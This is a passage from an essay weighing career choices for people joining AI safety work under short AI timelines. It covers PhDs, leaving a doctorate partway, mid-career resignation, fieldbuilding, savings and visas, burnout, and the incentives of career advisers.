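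That track record comes from people who had time to use their training. Gleave also offers impressions instead of figures, and people who complete good doctorates were often already strong researchers when they started. But he seems to have been right that the field has too few people who can supervise others, which hiring managers confirmed in late 2025.

The obvious objection to a doctorate is that transformative AI may come too soon for it to be worth the time. A commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* replied that research need not be useful in every possible world. The commenter thought a doctorate could plausibly make someone's research three times as good, because a few researchers achieve far more than the rest. If it did, the commenter argued, it could be worth having only half as long to do research, since the total value of the research would be one and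 a half times as great.

The estimate of half the time is about right for someone who starts in 2027 and whose median date for transformative AI is 2032. With a median of 2029 and a constant hazard rate, less than a fifth of the expected time would remain after a five-year doctorate, and work of triple the quality would achieve only about half as much as starting at once. The commenter's defence therefore holds for people with medium timelines, but not for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. Even the commenter thought that people who want to reduce existential risk should do a doctorate only if it contributes directly to alignment.

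### When the thesis is safety work

Another commenter thought Gleave had overstated the drawback of a doctorate, since a doctoral student can do AI safety research throughout, as Stephen Casper did. How much this helps depends on how valuable the thesis research is compared with the work the student would have done in a job. At a hazard rate of 0.2, if thesis research is worth 80% as much as work in a job, the break-even gain for a five-year doctorate falls from 172% to 34%.

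Reaching 80% may be hard. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by someone who started a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany and quit. In the discussion of the post, one participant recalled regularly dropping ideas for experiments because they thought they lacked the computing power. A student in that position falls further behind a colleague at a company every month, no matter how relevant their topic is.

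Some students discover that they chose the wrong training. 80,000 Hours describes Lauren Kuhns, who finished a master's in psychology in Amsterdam and went on to a doctorate despite a nagging doubt. She disliked it, left academia as soon as she had finished, and found that the degree hardly helped her get the jobs she wanted. Those years would have been a loss whenever AGI arrived, so a prospective student with similar doubts should probably turn down a doctorate even if they expect AGI in 2060.

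### Leaving a doctorate partway

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* responds to the worry about timelines by pointing out that students can leave before the six years are up if they come to expect transformative AI soon or get a better offer. If the department is a bad place to work, they can often visit another laboratory or work from an AI safety hub in Berkeley, Boston or London. The post warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and harm the safety community, presumably because the supervisor will hesitate to take another student with the same interests.

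Leaving also costs more in the ordinary job market than students may expect. Caplan notes that the evidence on graduate degrees is thin, but several studies find that the whole rise in pay comes from the diploma. On those results, someone who leaves a doctorate in the third year would earn no more than when they started. Returning is also harder than for undergraduates. According to MIT's *Withdrawal, readmission*, a department's graduate committee must approve a graduate student's return, and it considers how long the student was away and what resources the department expects to have, so a good student could be refused because the money has gone to someone else.

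A person who took Gleave's advice and started a PhD in autumn 2024 is now in the third year and may have three left. Only the remaining years matter to the decision, since the others are already spent. At a hazard rate of 0.2, finishing would have to make the student 82% more useful than leaving today, or 41% if thesis work is worth half as much as work in a job. By 2028, with about a year left, those figures would be 22% and 11%. The reason to finish gets stronger the longer someone stays, as with the last year of college, so a student who expects to leave should do it early.

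The student with two offers could test this option before relying on it by asking the doctoral supervisor whether the thesis can be on AI safety, how much computing power the group has, and what happened to the last student who took a year's leave. A bad reaction to the last question would suggest that taking leave could be difficult. If all three answers are good, the doctorate is a much smaller bet than five years out of the field.

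### Resigning in mid-career

Someone well into their career can contribute more to AI safety than someone starting out, but also has more to lose. If an experienced manager stays in their job and transformative AI arrives in 2029, AI safety organisations will have gone without a kind of person they struggle to hire. If the manager resigns and AI progress stalls, their loss depends on what work they can return to.

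Suppose a 38-year-old resigns in 2027, works in AI safety for five years and then returns to their old profession at their old salary. American workers' pay typically grows by about 1.9% a year at that age, so they would earn about 9% less than if they had stayed. Many people would accept that loss if they guessed wrong, but they may not be rehired at the same level. A civil servant who re-enters two grades lower could lose several times as much, and in some professions a licence lapses or the technology changes while they are away.

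80,000 Hours describes the successful career change of Rashida Polk, who had been a nurse for eight years when she decided to work on preventing pandemics. She got into the Horizon Fellowship and within two years was working on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19. Nurses are in demand almost everywhere, so she could probably have gone back if the fellowship hadn't led to a job, whereas someone who gives up a law firm partnership can't count on getting it back.

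Benjamin Todd's reassurance that people who switch will have time to return to their previous path therefore holds better for some jobs than others. It is weakest for fieldbuilding, the work of recruiting and training people for AI safety. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career review from Todd's own organisation, 80,000 Hours, lists "relatively weak career capital outside AI safety" among the drawbacks. Helping to run an AI policy fellowship means little to an employer who has never heard of it, whereas published research or a senator's recommendation helps people get jobs in other fields. Fieldbuilders also tend to get less training from experienced colleagues. Even within AI safety, moving from research or policy into fieldbuilding is easier than moving the other way.

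Those are often the jobs a mid-career newcomer can get. The review cites an estimate by two fieldbuilding organisations that programmes would train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 but only about 300 people for other work. When the think tank IAPS advertised a three-month policy fellowship, thousands applied, but only a few qualified people applied for the job of helping to run it. An experienced organiser who wants to start soon will face the least competition for the kind of work that is hardest to explain to a future employer.

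80,000 Hours replies that fieldbuilding teaches social and entrepreneurial skills, which AI will probably make more valuable, and that people in fast-growing projects can advance quickly. This is a fair answer for someone who hired a team and managed a budget, because any company understands that experience, but it is less convincing for someone who spent three years holding introductory conversations with students. Before accepting a fieldbuilding job, a candidate could write the two lines that would describe it on a CV for their old profession. If those lines would puzzle a recruiter, the move will probably be hard to reverse, and the candidate can decide whether it is still worth making.

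Going back might also be harder for everyone at once if transformative AI arrives late. If progress stalled, donors might lose interest in AI safety, and many people would be looking for other work in the same year.

### Savings, dependants and visas

How long a person can go without a salary after a wrong bet depends on their savings and spending. Someone with $40,000 who spends $2,500 a month has 16 months. A parent with the same savings who spends $6,000 a month has less than seven, which barely covers a six-month job search and leaves little for the move back. A partner's income can make the savings last much longer. Parents also tend to be less able to move to Berkeley or London for three months, or to accept a grant that might not be renewed.

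Visas can matter more than savings. A foreign worker whose right to stay depends on one employer may have to leave the country soon after resigning, so they need a signed offer from an organisation that can sponsor them before they give notice. Small nonprofits may never have sponsored a visa, so it is worth asking at the first interview whether they can.

People can do much of the preparation without resigning. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that many people could find a job after about 100 hours of reading and conversations, which is roughly three months at eight hours a week. A person can also organise a local event or join a project part-time to find out whether they like the work. MATS began as a part-time project run by students at Stanford.

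For most people with dependants, the sensible order is to prepare in the evenings, get an offer, ask the current employer for unpaid leave, and resign only if the employer refuses. The exception is someone who could do something important in the next six months but cannot do it while employed. Very few people are in that position, and most of them will have been approached by a prospective employer.

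### Anxiety and burnout

Talk of short timelines can hurt people before they make any career decision. *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* reports that high-school students taking courses designed by the education company Kira Learning were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction, and they did not want to be part of that. The article calls the arguments that AI could cause extinction vague and says they amount to "it could happen".

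The students' distress is a real harm, but it doesn't show whether the danger is exaggerated. Doctors also give patients frightening news, and they can do it well or badly. It helps to explain how uncertain the forecast is and what the listener can do about it. Telling a 17-year-old that AI may end the world by 2029 does neither. Fear is also a poor guide to the decisions in this section, because it makes an irreversible step feel more serious than a leave of absence that would free the same hours.

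People who believe the work is urgent can exhaust themselves. The student in Atlanta described feeling that there was no time to sit and think, but also wanting to understand the arguments properly. Suppose someone spends a year working 30% harder than they can sustain, then needs six months off to recover. They will have done more than a colleague who works steadily only if AI arrives within about 16 months. By the time they recover, they will be about ten weeks of work behind.

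Sprinting makes sense for someone who expects the decisive moment within a year, but such forecasts can change quickly. Jurkovic moved his median date by two years in February and back again in November. A person who sprinted at each revision would have little energy left when the decisive year came.

### Advisers who don't pay for their mistakes

When advice to act urgently turns out wrong, the person who followed it loses a degree or a salary, and the adviser doesn't share that loss. An adviser whose organisation recruits for AI safety also gains from each person who joins. Even sincere advisers therefore have a reason to underrate these losses.

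80,000 Hours accepts that fieldbuilding can backfire, for instance by steering people away from better options or giving them advice that doesn't suit them. It says it has seen this happen but thinks good outcomes are much more common. It argues that most people just think harder about their careers and tend to notice when advice doesn't fit. Its own history is evidence against the claim that people notice. For years, engaged readers followed its early advice to go into consulting, and staff, not readers, concluded that this had been a poor choice for most of them. A 19-year-old student has even less experience to judge by.

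Advice to wait can also do harm. If an adviser recommends a five-year doctorate and transformative AI arrives in the third year, the student bears the loss rather than the adviser. Since advice to wait and advice to act now can both lose someone years, it helps to compare how hard each would be to undo. An adviser can usually find an option that lets the person return. For example, a student who takes a year's leave can act almost as quickly as one who drops out, and loses much less if the advice was wrong.

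Advisers and funders could also take on some of the risk. A funder that encourages people to resign could promise several months' pay to those who find no work, or cover the last year's tuition for a student who returns. Advisers could contact everyone who left a course or a job after speaking to them and publish what those people were doing two years later, including the ones who went back. Until advisers publish this, someone about to resign can ask one to introduce them to two people who did the same and regretted it.
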